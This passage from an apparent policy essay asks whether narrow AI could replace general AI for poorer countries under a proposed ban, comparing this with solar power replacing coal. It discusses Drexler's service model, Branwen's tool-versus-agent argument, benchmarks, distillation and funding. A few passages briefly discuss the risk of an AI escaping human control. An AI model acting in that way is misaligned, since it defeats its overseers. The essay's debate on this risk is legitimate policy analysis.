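Her argument about bottlenecks is right for some tools and wrong for others, usually depending on whether the user can take the next step. A farmer who expects a poor monsoon can spend less on seed without help. A pupil who gets a clear explanation of fractions has already received most of the benefit. Many clinics can supply the test and drugs that a tuberculosis patient needs, but most can't provide the radiotherapy that a cancer patient may need. Business advice falls in between, because following it takes money and judgement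 that many owners don't have.

The monsoon forecasts also weaken her argument about office work. Measures of which jobs AI could speed up give farming a low score because a language model can't plough or weed. But farmers make expensive decisions under uncertainty every year, and a forecast can improve those decisions. AI may therefore be worth more to an agricultural country than these measures suggest, though one study in one Indian state can't establish how much more.

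The argument about complements only partly applies to small AI. Nuru works without a connection, and Ask Viamo Anything works on the kind of phone that many poor families already own. Someone still has to charge the phone, and few households in the Rwandan trial of solar kits managed to do so. Careful design can also reduce the need for data and bandwidth at the point of use, but it can't supply a clinic with drugs or a farmer with credit.

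Mousa and the World Bank agree more than their titles suggest about what AI needs to be useful. Both think it will achieve little without electricity, skills and working institutions, and both expect rich countries to gain more on present trends. The World Bank is more hopeful that governments will supply what is missing. The record of rural electrification gives some reason to think, as Mousa does, that this could take a long time, but the trials in tutoring and screening show that some tools can help before then.

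## Can narrow AI replace general AI as solar power replaces coal power?

Narrow AI can stand in for general AI in some tasks, such as forecasting the weather, but it can't replace it the way solar power replaces coal power. Electricity is the same product whether it comes from sunlight or coal. A refrigerator in Karachi runs as well on power from rooftop panels as on power from a coal plant, as long as the power comes at the right time. But a narrow AI tool does only its own task. A clinic with software for reading chest X-rays can't use it to answer a question about a child's fever or to write to the district office for more drugs.

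A country that gives up coal needs only one substitute, such as solar power, with enough capacity and storage for the night, but a country that gives up general AI needs a separate substitute for each thing general AI would have done. Some of these would never repay their cost. Suppose it costs $2 million to build and test an advice tool for one crop in one language, and each farmer who uses it gains $5 a year. With 4 million users, the gains cover the cost in about five weeks. With 20,000 users, they take 20 years. A general system that could already handle the crop and the language could serve those 20,000 farmers at very little extra cost.

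### Thurber's tests applied to AI

Energy for Growth Hub points out that people must specify what a new technology replaces before they can apply Mark Thurber's three tests for a leapfrog. That is difficult when countries would be skipping general AI, because nobody knows exactly what it would do.

Thurber asks whether rich countries have already proved the new technology. They have for many narrow AI tools. The European weather centre, for example, has run an AI forecasting model alongside its conventional one since 2025. But success in one country is a less reliable guide to success in another for AI than for solar panels. A panel that works in Germany will also work in Pakistan, whereas the skin-disease app in the last section did far worse on dark skin in Uganda than in its developers' tests. An AI tool needs to have worked for people like those who will use it. For problems that are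 rare in rich countries, such as tuberculosis, a poorer country sometimes has to go first, as Kenya did with M-Pesa.

He also asks whether the technology avoids costly infrastructure. General AI would need enormous data centres, and Rethink Priorities' *What Do Increasing AI Capabilities Mean For Global Health and Development?* (2026) reports that over 90% of the most advanced AI computing capacity is in the United States and China. A narrow model that runs on a laptop doesn't need such data centres, but this saves a poorer country less than it seems to, because the country could use general AI over the internet without building its own, as its people use ChatGPT now. Narrow tools save the most where there is no reliable internet connection. With either kind of AI, a country would still have to pay for hospitals and roads.

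Equal function is the hardest test for narrow AI to pass. X-ray software is clearly better than having no radiologist, but whether a narrow tool is better than today's general-purpose models depends on the task. To match a future general AI that is as good as a specialist in every field, a collection of narrow tools would have to cover all those fields.

### Could many narrow systems do everything?

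The engineer K. Eric Drexler thinks narrow AI could replace general AI. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) proposes Comprehensive AI Services, a large and growing set of AI systems that each do particular jobs. He starts from the premise that people value AI for what it does, such as driving a car or proving a theorem, and that no single job requires every ability. In a talk at the EA Global conference (2018), he explained that "comprehensive" in his model replaces "general" in "artificial general intelligence".

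The number of jobs is unlimited, so Drexler needs a way to keep producing new systems. In outline, it works like this.

1. Somebody asks for a service that doesn't exist yet, such as a program that recognises a new cassava disease.
2. AI systems that specialise in AI development design the program, train it and test it.
3. People use the program and report its mistakes, and the development systems correct them.
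4. The program goes on recognising cassava disease. It does not redesign itself or take on other work.

Drexler argues that a set of narrow systems would be safer than one general agent. Engineers could test each component separately, reuse those that worked well, and have independent systems check each other's work for faults. He also thinks that training a system intensively for one bounded task makes it less likely to work on anything else.

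In this scheme the generality comes from step 2, where AI systems can build whatever other systems people ask for. A ban would probably forbid that step, since both the draft treaties and *A Narrow Path* are meant to keep AIs from building better AIs. Drexler accepts that his services would make it easier to build a general agent, and that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. So even if he is right that the world could have the benefits of general AI without a general agent, human programmers might not be able to deliver those benefits one tool at a time.

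The philosopher Nick Bostrom doubted that narrow AI could replace general AI. In a passage from his book *Superintelligence*, quoted in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, he called it infeasible to write special software for every task a general intelligence could profitably do. He added that some tasks would change and new ones would appear before the programmers finished.

The essay that quotes him, by the independent writer Gwern Branwen, makes a related case. Branwen compares tools, which give people information and leave the decision to them, with agents, which act by themselves. He expects agents to win because of their advantages in speed and learning.

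His argument about speed uses Amdahl's law. If a machine takes over a step that used to fill a share p of a job's time, the whole job can go at most 1/(1−p) times as fast, even if the machine works instantly. When a person's decisions take up half the time, p is 0.5 and the job can go at most twice as fast, so a company that wants to go faster than that has to remove the person.

He argues that an agent can learn by choosing what to study and seeing what happens when it tries something. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, first learned to predict human players' moves and became superhuman only after playing against itself. An agent can also do whatever a tool can, by answering a question and then stopping.

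Supporters of a ban say something similar. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that AIs tend to behave more like agents as companies train them to be more effective. That supports their argument that general AI is dangerous, but if agents are better at most things, it is harder to claim that the world would lose little by going without general AI.

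Branwen's arguments have less force against narrow AI in poorer countries than they first appear. He compares tools with agents, but a narrow system can be an agent. AlphaGo was one, though it could only play Go. A self-driving car is another, and the draft treaties name self-driving cars among the things an international agency could exempt. Speed also matters less in a clinic than on a trading floor. If reading the X-ray takes a tenth of the time between a patient's arrival and the start of treatment, even instant reading makes the process only about 1.1 times as fast, because the patient spends the rest of the time waiting for a laboratory test or for drugs.

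Branwen's remark that people want results rather than advice is a bigger problem. The business assistant that researchers tested in Kenya helped only the owners who were already good at acting on advice. An agent that ordered stock and chased unpaid bills might have helped some of the others, although it would still have needed money to buy the stock.

### Where specialised systems still lead

Recent tests of real systems give each side some support. In weather forecasting, specialised models are well ahead. The review *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) concludes that no agent built on a language model matches them at predicting numbers such as tomorrow's temperature or wind speed. Language models are more useful once the forecast is made, for example in turning it into a warning and deciding which local authority should receive it.

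The gap is even wider in predicting protein structure. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which drug designers want to know. In *Calpha*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) gave 180 protein chains to four general-purpose models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, and asked each to write out the position of every amino acid without using other software. They scored the answers from 0 to 1, where 1 is a perfect match with the real shape.

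| System | Range of average scores on three sets of proteins |
|---|---|
| Random chain | 0.14 to 0.15 |
| Four general-purpose models | 0.15 to 0.22 |
| ESMFold, a specialised model | 0.75 to 0.90 |

The general-purpose models did barely better than chance. Liu and colleagues then tried to build the skill into a general-purpose model by training a 9-billion-parameter language model to read proteins and pass its results to a folding program. The combination worked, but on proteins from a recent prediction contest it scored 0.635, compared with 0.682 when the folding program got its information directly from a protein model. Some of that difference may come from how the two systems were trained. The language model also became worse at other things, with its accuracy on a set of general exam questions falling from 77.4% to 70.3%.

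Predicting power cuts is a more everyday example. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Forced Outage Risk Prediction* (2026) compared language models with conventional programs that learn from tables of figures. It scored them by macro-F1, which is higher when a system catches more outages with fewer false alarms, up to a perfect 1. Given a weather forecast, one conventional program scored 0.74 over the next three hours, while GPT-4.1 scored roughly 0.60 to 0.63 for every period it was asked about. Over twelve hours and without a forecast, the conventional program scored 0.61, which left it with almost no advantage. GPT-4.1 dates from early 2025, and newer models might do better.

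These comparisons understate what a general system can do, because it can run the specialised software. A chatbot that cannot predict a protein's shape can run ESMFold to get it, then explain what the shape means for a patient, which ESMFold cannot do. In *Zephyrus* (2025), access to weather data and analysis tools raised one language model's share of correct answers to questions about the weather from 17% to 61%. However, every model tested, all now a year old, failed completely at forecasting the global climate over three months.

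The same arrangement could be useful under a ban. The draft treaties would allow existing general-purpose models and most new narrow ones, so a farmer could ask an old language model a question and it could consult a new forecasting model. The forecasts could keep improving, while the conversation would stay about as good as it was when the ban began. The language model would fill gaps between narrow tools, much as a battery supplies power when a solar panel produces none.

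### Where general-purpose models overtook them

In competition mathematics, a general-purpose model overtook specialised systems within a year. In 2024 Google DeepMind tested two specialised systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. They scored 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal result, but people had to translate the problems into a formal language first, and some solutions took days. In 2025 a version of Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, that had been given extra training in mathematics scored 35, a gold-medal result, working in ordinary English within the contest's time limit.

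Something similar happened in programming. OpenAI entered a model called o1-ioi in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), after training it further on programming and designing an elaborate procedure for choosing which of its answers to submit. It scored 213 points out of 600. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that a later general-purpose model, o3, scored 395.64 on the same problems, above the gold medal threshold of about 360, with the same limit on submissions and a much simpler procedure. This shows how quickly a better general model can make specialist engineering unnecessary, though it doesn't isolate the effect of generality, because o3 had also received more training.

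Specialisation still helps once the general model is good enough. Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, adapted a 550-billion-parameter general-purpose model from Nvidia for the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics. Under the contestants' time limits and without internet access, it scored 535.4, compared with 498.27 for the best human contestant. The result is unofficial because the organisers did not supervise the run. The specialised system still depended on a general-purpose model, one far too large to run on a phone.

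The two groups of tasks require systems to learn from different material. Weather and protein models learn from huge collections of measurements, which ordinary text hardly describes. Programming problems are stated in words, and solving them takes the kind of reasoning that people write down. Both groups include many jobs that matter for development. Monsoon forecasting and X-ray reading resemble the weather and protein cases, so narrow tools may well match a general system there for some time. Tutoring, legal help and advice to shopkeepers are closer to programming. For these, the best "narrow" tool is likely to be an adapted general-purpose model, and its quality will depend on how good the original model was.

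### Would small AI keep improving if large models were frozen?

Developers often improve a small model by distillation, which means training it on the outputs of a larger one. A company that wanted a small model to advise cassava farmers could collect thousands of farmers' questions, have a large model write a reasoned answer to each, and ask local experts to remove the bad answers. It would then train the small model to produce the remaining answers. After training, the small model works without the large one.

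Ficek and colleagues measured how much this can achieve. They took a smaller Nvidia model, which has 30 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion at a time, and trained it on 1.2 million worked answers from DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The table shows how often each model succeeded on three sets of programming problems, with one attempt per problem. The IOI figures are percentages of the available points.

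| Test | Small model before | Small model after distillation | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI 2025 | 21.7% | 46.7% | 55.3% |
| ICPC 2025, a university contest | 16.9% | 47.3% | 65.8% |
| LiveCodeBench Pro | 17.6% | 70.7% | 69.5% |

On the IOI problems, distillation closed about three-quarters of the gap between the two models (25 of 33.6 percentage points). On LiveCodeBench Pro, the small model scored slightly higher than the model it was distilled from.

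The small model learned much less without a teacher. When Ficek and colleagues trained it with reinforcement learning alone, its IOI score rose only from 21.7% to 24.9%. In this method, the model writes programs, a computer checks whether they work, and training makes successful approaches more likely. Using the same method after distillation added another 1.8 points.

A ban along the lines of the draft treaties would still permit this sort of distillation, as long as the training method was allowed. Even if every worked answer had been 262,000 tokens long, the most the training could handle at once, going through them three times would have taken

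6 × (3 × 10^9) × (3 × 1.2 × 10^6 × 262,000) ≈ 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP.

The draft treaties allow almost six times as much further training for an older model, though they would require the developer to report a run of that size. (The figure leaves out the work that DeepSeek's model did in writing the answers.)

Small models would probably keep improving for some time after a freeze, because most are still well behind the best large ones. As they caught up, distillation would help less and less, and developers would need other methods.

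One way to raise a score without training a better model is to let the model make more attempts. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, got a gold-medal score from gpt-oss-120b, a model anyone can download, by generating many solutions and choosing carefully among them. In the later work, Nvidia's small model raised its IOI score from 291 points to 468 when it wrote up to 200 programs in each of five rounds and saw the marks after each round. Up to 1,000 attempts at one problem would be far too expensive for a free service on a phone. The method also needs marks after each round, and a farmer can't mark five rounds of advice before planting.

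Reinforcement learning has the same limitation. It works well in programming because a computer can check an answer in seconds. A farmer may not know whether advice about fertiliser was good until the harvest, and even then the weather may explain the yield.

Narrow models that learn from measurements would be affected least. A forecasting model needs weather records and a protein model needs structures that laboratories have worked out, and neither needs a chatbot for training. A freeze on large language models would therefore slow the development of AI tutors and farm advisers much more than that of monsoon forecasting.

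#### Solar panels made with coal power

Solar power similarly depended at first on the technology it replaces. China makes most of the world's solar panels and still relies mainly on coal power. This is a weak objection to the panels, because within a couple of years a panel in a sunny country produces as much energy as was used to make it, and it then runs for decades without any coal. A distilled model likewise keeps working without the large model used to train it.

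Solar power can replace coal in the production of solar panels. A factory that switches from coal to solar power will make exactly the same panels, because the electricity is the same. A developer of small AI models who loses access to better large models has no equivalent replacement, because a small model's answers are usually worse training data than a large model's. Under a ban, small AI would therefore depend partly on large models built before the ban.

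### What would poorer countries forgo?

Published estimates of how much AI could add to growth vary widely, and most are about AI that falls short of general AI. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, estimated in 2024 that AI would raise the economy's productivity by a total of about 0.7% over ten years. Rethink Priorities gives his range as 0.71% to 1.1% and says optimists expect 7% or more.

Acemoglu's method shows where the disagreement comes from. He multiplied the share of the economy's tasks that AI would profitably take over within ten years by the average cost saving on those tasks. For the United States, he put the share at about 4.6% and the saving at about 15%, which gives 0.7%. If AI instead took over 30% of tasks and cut their cost by a quarter, the same calculation would give 7.5%. Neither calculation describes general AI, which by definition could do most intellectual work.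 The World Bank's optimistic scenario, in which AI adds 0.8 percentage points a year to developing countries' growth, doesn't assume general AI either.

Forecasts of much faster growth rest on a different idea. In an ordinary economy, adding machines without adding workers brings smaller and smaller gains, because somebody has to operate the machines. If AI and robots could do nearly all the work, an economy could spend its output on more of them, and those would produce more output in turn. In the simplest version,

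growth rate = s × A − d

where s is the share of output that people reinvest, A is the output that each dollar of machines produces in a year, and d is the share of machines that wear out. If s is 30%, A is 0.4 and d is 5%, the economy grows by 7% a year and doubles in about ten years. If better AI raises A to 0.8, it grows by 19% a year and doubles in four. These numbers are only an illustration. The model also assumes that robots can do physical work as well as AI does office work, and that energy and raw materials never run short. If either assumption fails, growth will be slower.

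The same model is worrying for poorer countries because, when machines can do any job, the income goes to the machines' owners, and no employer will pay a worker much more than a machine would cost. Countries whose main advantage is cheap labour would have little left to sell. Africa produces less than 1% of the world's AI research, Rethink Priorities reports, and most of the value in the AI industry goes to early leaders such as the United States and China. Poorer countries could still gain from cheaper goods, and from richer countries' taxes or aid if those countries chose to share, but the growth figures don't guarantee that they would.

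Poorer countries might lose more from missed discoveries than from missed profits. A family in Malawi would benefit from a better malaria vaccine whichever country's AI helped to design it. But a powerful research AI would not necessarily work on malaria. Neglected tropical diseases account for about 12% of the global disease burden but receive less than 1% of research spending. Rethink Priorities expects AI drug discovery to favour diseases that are profitable to treat too, unless someone pays for work on the others. Narrow protein models, which a ban would mostly allow, could do some of this work if someone funded it.

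A ban might also reduce the harm that automation could do to poorer countries' export factories. Rethink Priorities warns that automation also threatens call centres, data entry and simple programming, which some economists had seen as an alternative to manufacturing. But chatbots already do much of what a call centre does, and factories can automate with narrow systems, so a ban would slow these losses without preventing them. It also would not stop a repressive government from using facial recognition on its own people, because facial recognition is narrow AI.

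How much a ban would cost poorer countries therefore depends heavily on how much wealth general AI would have created and whether its owners would have shared it, and these have little to do with the quality of narrow AI. Poorer countries would hardly notice the absence of general AI if it would have added 1% to output over a decade. But if it would have made the world many times richer and its owners would have shared the proceeds, narrow AI could not come close to making up for the loss.

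### Coal has a record and general AI does not

Other countries have industrialised on coal, so a poor country that agrees to do without it has some idea of what it is giving up. It also has a grievance, because rich countries caused most of the past emissions, kept the resulting wealth, and now ask others to take a less certain route. This is much of the argument for rich countries helping to pay for clean energy in poorer ones.

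A ban on general AI agreed now would be fairer in one way than a rule against coal, because rich countries would not have benefited from the technology before forbidding it. The sacrifice would still be unequal, since an extra $500 a year means far more to someone who lives on $1,000 than to someone who lives on $50,000. If general AI would have raised incomes everywhere, people in the poorest countries would lose the most by going without it.

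The fairness of a ban also depends on when it starts. Rich countries already use general-purpose models far more than poor countries do. If governments imposed a ban only after American and Chinese companies had profited for several more years from systems close to general AI, poorer countries' complaint would start to resemble the one about coal.

### Why small exemptions are harder to grant

Greenhouse gases, like CFCs, do their damage gradually. If a treaty lets a country that produces 0.1% of the world's emissions burn coal for another ten years, that country adds roughly 0.1% to each year's warming. Other countries can estimate the harm in advance, decide whether to accept it, and make up for it by cutting their own emissions a little more.

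Suppose supporters of a ban on general AI are right that a single system could cause a catastrophe, and each exempted system has a 1% chance of doing so, independently of the others. With n exemptions, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − (0.99)^n

which is 1% for one exemption, about 10% for ten and about 50% for 70. At first the risk also builds up almost in proportion to the number of exemptions, as emissions do. But a single exemption can bring about the whole of the harm, and no other country can offset it by being more careful. In practice nobody knows whether the figure for a given system is 1% or one in a million, so governments could not set a safe allowance even if they wanted to. People who think the true figure is tiny will find the strictness unreasonable, and they may be right.

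This risk depends on the kind of system, not on the size or wealth of the country asking for it. An AI that could escape human control would be as dangerous in Lilongwe as in California. A model that only predicts rainfall has almost no chance of causing a global disaster, so an agency could exempt it for anyone who asked. A poorer country that wanted a large weather model would therefore have a good case. If it wanted a general-purpose model more powerful than the limit allowed, it would probably be refused, as a rich country would, however badly it needed doctors and teachers.

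## Who made solar power cheap, and who would do the same for narrow AI?

Poorer countries began buying solar panels in large numbers only after others had spent decades and a great deal of money making them cheap. American and Japanese taxpayers paid first, then German electricity customers, then Chinese local governments and the owners of loss-making factories. Similarly, companies hoping to sell far more powerful systems paid for the models that many cheap small-AI tools run on. A ban on general AI would remove much of their reason to keep paying, and it is unclear who would replace them.

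### The learning curve

Solar electricity became about 1,000 times cheaper between 1957 and 2005, and has become about ten times cheaper since, according to Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* The price of panels has followed a pattern that the engineer Theodore Wright described in 1936, when he was studying the cost of aeroplanes. Each time the total quantity ever produced doubles, the price falls by roughly the same percentage, known as the learning rate. If the learning rate is L, then

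price after n doublings = starting price × (1 − L)^n

With a learning rate of 20%, the price falls by 20% each time total output doubles, so ten doublings cut it to about 11% of the starting price (0.8^10). Ten doublings multiply total output by about a thousand. A new industry can grow that much quickly because it starts from so little, which is why a few determined buyers can make a big difference early on.

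Between 1976 and 2019, the world's solar capacity grew from 0.3 to 578,553 megawatts, or almost 21 doublings, and the price of panels fell from $106 to $0.38 per watt. Our World in Data's *Learning curves* puts the learning rate, the fall in price with each doubling of capacity, at 20%, close to the average of published studies. The start and end prices imply a rate of about 24%, since at 20% panels would still have cost about $1 per watt in 2019.

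Falling prices also lead people to buy more, so the pattern alone doesn't show that production makes things cheaper. Economists separated the two effects by studying American weapons in the Second World War, when the army bought more because of the war, not because prices had fallen. Prices dropped as production rose, and the decline slowed when demand shrank after the war.

Most products, including bicycles, refrigerators and coal power plants, have no such curve and don't keep getting cheaper at a steady rate as production grows. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also warns that early estimates of 20% for other goods almost surely came from unrepresentative samples.

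### The countries that paid

After the oil shock of 1973, the United States government began buying solar panels in batches, setting tougher targets for price and efficiency each time. Under this "Block Buy" programme and others like it, the cost of panels fell to a fifth of its 1974 level by 1981, according to Science|Business' *How cheap solar power could have arrived decades ago*. Ronald Reagan's administration then cut the government's solar programme by 90% in three years. Japan took the lead in the 1990s by subsidising rooftop panels, and by 2000 it was installing more than 15,000 systems a year.

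Germany then created a mass market. Its feed-in tariff gave anyone who produced solar power a long-term contract at a price above what customers paid for electricity, and the government raised that price substantially in 2000 and 2004 (MacroPolo (2021)). A farmer knew years ahead what panels on his barn would earn, so a bank could safely lend him the money to buy them. Germany made up more than half the world market between 2004 and 2007.

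This was expensive. Germans were paying about €10 billion a year for solar power by early 2016. They paid an average of 30 cents per kilowatt-hour, although power from new panels cost only 10 cents, according to *How Germany helped bring down the cost of PV* (Morris, 2016). At 10 cents, the same electricity would have cost about €6.7 billion less a year. The American energy expert Hal Harvey said the Germans "were not really buying power — they were buying a price decline".

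Germany had its own reasons too. Hermann Scheer, a member of parliament who championed the law, said that Germans should take responsibility for climate change but also needed to get the industry moving at home. Germany largely failed to achieve the second goal. A new government wound down the subsidies in the early 2010s, which helped bankrupt some of the country's leading solar firms, and Chinese companies took over the market Germany had built.

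Chinese cities subsidised solar firms at different times and to different degrees. In *Ray of Hope?*, Banares-Sanchez, Burgess and colleagues (2026) compared cities that introduced subsidies with similar cities that didn't, and found that patenting rose by 64% in the subsidised cities. Using a model of the whole industry that accounts for firms moving between cities and learning from each other, they attribute 40% to 50% of the changes in solar prices, innovation and revenues between 2004 and 2020 to the subsidies. Each dollar of subsidy brought Chinese citizens about $1.65 in benefits, not counting cleaner air.

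Baumgärtner and Farmer also credit China with about half of the tenfold fall in solar prices since 2006. They base this on a cruder comparison with prices in protected markets such as Japan. Most of the proportional fall came before China's rise. But a household in Lagos could not have afforded solar power at ten times today's price, so the last tenfold fall mattered most to people in poorer countries.

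Growth in the market for panels lowered their cost more than research did, at least in later years. MIT Climate's *Explaining the plummeting cost of solar power* (2018) describes a study that attributes about 60% of the fall in panel costs between 1980 and 2012 to policies that enlarged the market, and roughly 30% to government research. Research contributed more in the early years, and bigger factories contributed more later.

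### Panels at nine cents a watt

By 2024, Chinese companies had built enough factories to make about twice as many panels as the world wanted, and the average wholesale price fell that year by nearly 45% to $0.09 per watt (GlobalMarkets' *Developing nations achieve massive solar power growth*). At that price, a 400-watt panel costs $36. Buyers in the United States, which restricts Chinese panels, paid an average of $0.29 per watt in the third quarter of 2024, according to the American energy laboratory NLR. Poorer countries got the low price partly because they let the panels in. Pakistan, for example, had loosened its import duties.

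Panel makers were selling at a loss, which probably explains some of the recent fall in prices. The major manufacturers lost more than $7 billion in 2024, according to the research network IEA PVPS (2025), and Chinese firms lost another $1.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026 (Grist's *China’s solar industry is losing money. The country is doubling down anyway*). According to Science|Business, panel prices fell by 79% in the two decades after 1981, while capacity grew a hundredfold, and by 96% in the next two, while it grew six hundredfold. Prices therefore fell by about 21% for each doubling of capacity in the first period and 29% in the second.

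Prices this low may not last. When China announced it would end a 9% tax rebate on exported panels in April 2026, prices rose by more than 30% within weeks as buyers rushed to order, and traders expected about $0.12 per watt for the second half of the year (pv magazine, *China PV module prices expected to hit $0.12/W in H2*, 2026). In September the government introduced standards to discourage sales below cost (Caixin Global, *China Moves to Rein In Solar Price War as Oversupply Batters Industry*, 2026). But demand outside China was weak, and SMM's *Costs Rise, Buyers Resist* (2026) reports no broad recovery in prices there between July and September.

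Cheap panels also leave a poorer country with other costs. In 2023 the panels for a solar installation cost about $260 per kilowatt, while the other equipment, labour and permits cost between $300 and $900. Baumgärtner and Farmer work out the cost of solar electricity as

cost per kilowatt-hour = (I × C + O) / Y

where I is the cost of building the installation, C is the share of that cost that investors must recover each year, O is the yearly cost of running it, and Y is the electricity it produces in a year. Take an installation that costs $985 per kilowatt, needs 1% of that for yearly upkeep and produces 1,200 kilowatt-hours a year for each kilowatt. If investors need 5% a year, the electricity costs about 5 cents. If they need 20%, as they may in a risky country, the same installation produces electricity at about 17 cents.

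Wind power shows what can happen when only part of a technology gets cheaper. Turbine prices have fallen by about 4% a year since 1980, but the cost of installing turbines has not fallen, perhaps because bigger turbines are harder to put up. Baumgärtner and Farmer therefore expect wind power to stop getting cheaper at about 3.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, while solar power keeps getting cheaper.

### Who pays for small AI today?

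The companies that build large general-purpose models pay for much of small AI, mostly as a side effect of other plans. The developers of PROMPTS, the Kenyan service for mothers, started from a model that Meta had already trained, and others make small models by distilling large ones. The largest American AI companies are spending $750 billion on infrastructure in 2026 to win customers for the most capable systems, and this spending also lowers the cost of a Swahili health service.

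Solar power also once depended on another industry. Until the mid-2000s, panel makers got most of their silicon from suppliers to the computer industry. Panels need far more silicon than chips do, so when German demand took off, silicon ran short and panel prices stopped falling until manufacturers had built their own silicon plants. Solar's shortage came from rising demand, whereas a ban would reduce small AI's supply by stopping the large models while demand for small ones was still growing. Developers would then need someone to pay for training the models they now get free.

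Some governments already pay for AI that the market would neglect. In 2022, India launched Bhashini, a translation service for public offices. A pensioner in Odisha can use it to file a complaint in Odia instead of Hindi. The service handles more than 300 million translations a month in 35 languages, according to *How emerging economies are changing the AI race* (2026), an opinion article in the Abu Dhabi newspaper The National. That figure doesn't show how many people got a pension or a subsidy they would otherwise have missed.

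Indians speak more than 1,200 languages, and Bhashini still doesn't cover most of them. The missing languages have fewer speakers and usually much less written text for a model to learn from. Mousa points out that most of the training data for the leading models is in English. Medical data has similar gaps. General-purpose models from 2025 scored under 20% on a new set of West African cases of neglected diseases such as leprosy and yaws, because such cases are rare in their training data.

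Money for the surrounding system also matters. According to The National, Pacific islands could already buy solar panels, so the United Arab Emirates helped them adopt solar power by paying for feasibility studies, grid work and operator training. In Tonga, a solar project now supplies up to 70% of peak demand. A similar AI programme would pay for testing, local data and staff as well as software.

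### Where would the money go under a ban?

If companies could no longer build general AI, some of the money and talent might move to narrow AI. One per cent of $750 billion is $7.5 billion a year, the same order of magnitude as Germany's payments for solar power. China's experience suggests that firms and inventors respond when governments pay for a particular technology. The early computer chip industry also depended largely on American defence contracts in the 1960s. When the Montreal Protocol phased out CFCs, chemical companies built factories for the substitutes.

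The chemical companies had an easy decision, though, because people still wanted refrigerators when they could no longer buy ones with CFCs. An investor who bought shares in an AI company hoping to own general AI has no particular reason to invest in software for cassava farmers instead. The money could go into property or pharmaceuticals, or back to shareholders.

American solar research after 1981 is a warning of what happens when a large funder leaves. Doyne Farmer was working at Los Alamos National Laboratory when the Reagan administration closed its solar group, one of the world's leading ones. Gregory Nemet, who wrote a history of the industry, says that engineers had essentially invented the modern panel by about 1985, and that afterwards it mostly needed larger-scale production. Solar power kept getting cheaper in the 1980s and 1990s, but it may have become cheap a decade or more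 later than it could have.

Neither history is a close match, because no government had banned a more powerful technology related to solar power. The draft treaties would also restrict AI developers from using better training methods that brought superintelligence closer, whereas solar engineers could adopt any improvement they discovered. Narrow AI might therefore progress more slowly than solar did, even with generous funding.

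A ban could leave some data centres with spare capacity, which their owners might rent out cheaply, as Chinese factories now sell their surplus panels. But this would help local tools less than it seems. The Kenyan farm-advice company described earlier could adapt its model in about four minutes on 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips running at full speed. Collecting good advice in the right language and testing the answers on farmers would take far longer and cost far more. As with wind power, the cost of a finished tool may stop falling when only the software gets cheaper.

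The money that stayed in AI would probably go to tools that people in rich countries want. Poorer countries would benefit where they need the same tools. A better weather model or a new method of designing proteins is useful almost everywhere. Pakistan got its cheap solar panels in the same way, because German farmers had wanted the same product. But a health service in Swahili has few customers in Germany, so someone would have to fund it deliberately.

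The Block Buy programme suggests a way to fund narrow AI, through what economists now call an advance market commitment. Governments or donors could promise to pay a set amount for every tuberculosis X-ray that software reads, provided the software meets a standard of accuracy in local clinics. Developers would compete to meet the standard, and the funders would owe nothing for tools that failed. This would suit tools with measurable results better than tutoring or farm advice. It would also need a funder willing to pay for benefits that go mainly to other countries, whereas Germany and China both funded solar power expecting to gain industries of their own, as China did.

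### What the buyer keeps

A household that has bought a solar panel no longer needs the company that made it. When China ended its export rebate, new panels became more expensive, but the panels already on roofs in Lagos went on producing power at no extra charge. Panels do wear out, however. Buyers have usually expected them to last 20 to 25 years, but an industry expert quoted in PV Tech's *The industry is producing more than it can install* thinks owners of the cheapest may have to replace them after ten.

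A downloaded open model gives its user similar independence. A clinic can keep running it if the developer goes bankrupt or changes its prices. The software doesn't wear out, but the information in it goes out of date. A farm-advice model won't cover a pest that arrived last year unless someone adds it, and a health service needs new instructions when the recommended drug changes. The clinic also needs a computer to run the model on, and may have to buy a new one every few years.

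Users of a hosted service have much less security, because the model stays on the supplier's computers. In June 2026, the United States government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign access to two of its models, Mythos and Fable, less than two weeks after the company extended access to Mythos to institutions in 15 partner countries. The government later lifted the restriction. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026) treats the episode as a reminder of how much of the world depends on American decisions for the most advanced AI. A company can also raise its prices or retire a model, and a ministry that has built its services around that model then has to pay more or start again.

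How much this matters depends on what else the ministry could use. Winter-Levy and his co-authors call the gap between the best systems and cheap or open alternatives the "frontier premium". If the gap is small, a country that loses access can switch to an open model and notice little difference. A ban like the one in the draft treaties would stop the best systems from pulling much further ahead, which would limit how much a country could lose by losing access. But it would also stop developers from publishing new open models above the training limit, so any gap that existed when the ban began might never close.

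Most governments can't avoid the choice by building everything at home. The National reports that the Global South, excluding China and India, has less than 3% of the world's high-performance computing capacity. The article defines sovereignty more modestly, as the ability to inspect AI systems, set standards for them and change suppliers without bringing the state to a halt. A government could get partway there by requiring that it keep its own data and that a second supplier be able to run the service.

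### Who would keep the profits?

Mousa thinks the benefits of using AI are small compared with the benefits of owning it. American and Chinese companies own the fifty top-ranked general-purpose models, and she expects other countries to import AI and pay foreign companies for it. She argues that if AI can one day work without human help, poorer countries will not even earn money from hosting the work.

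David Grigorian makes the case for adoption in *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* (2026). He accepts that heavily indebted governments have little money for costly AI industries, but thinks they can improve governance and create conditions in which businesses put AI to good use. The two views are compatible, because a product can make its owner rich and still benefit its users a great deal. Suppose a school pays $5 a year for each pupil to use an AI tutor, and the lessons are worth $50 to the pupil. Even if the whole $5 goes abroad, the school and pupil together are $45 better off.

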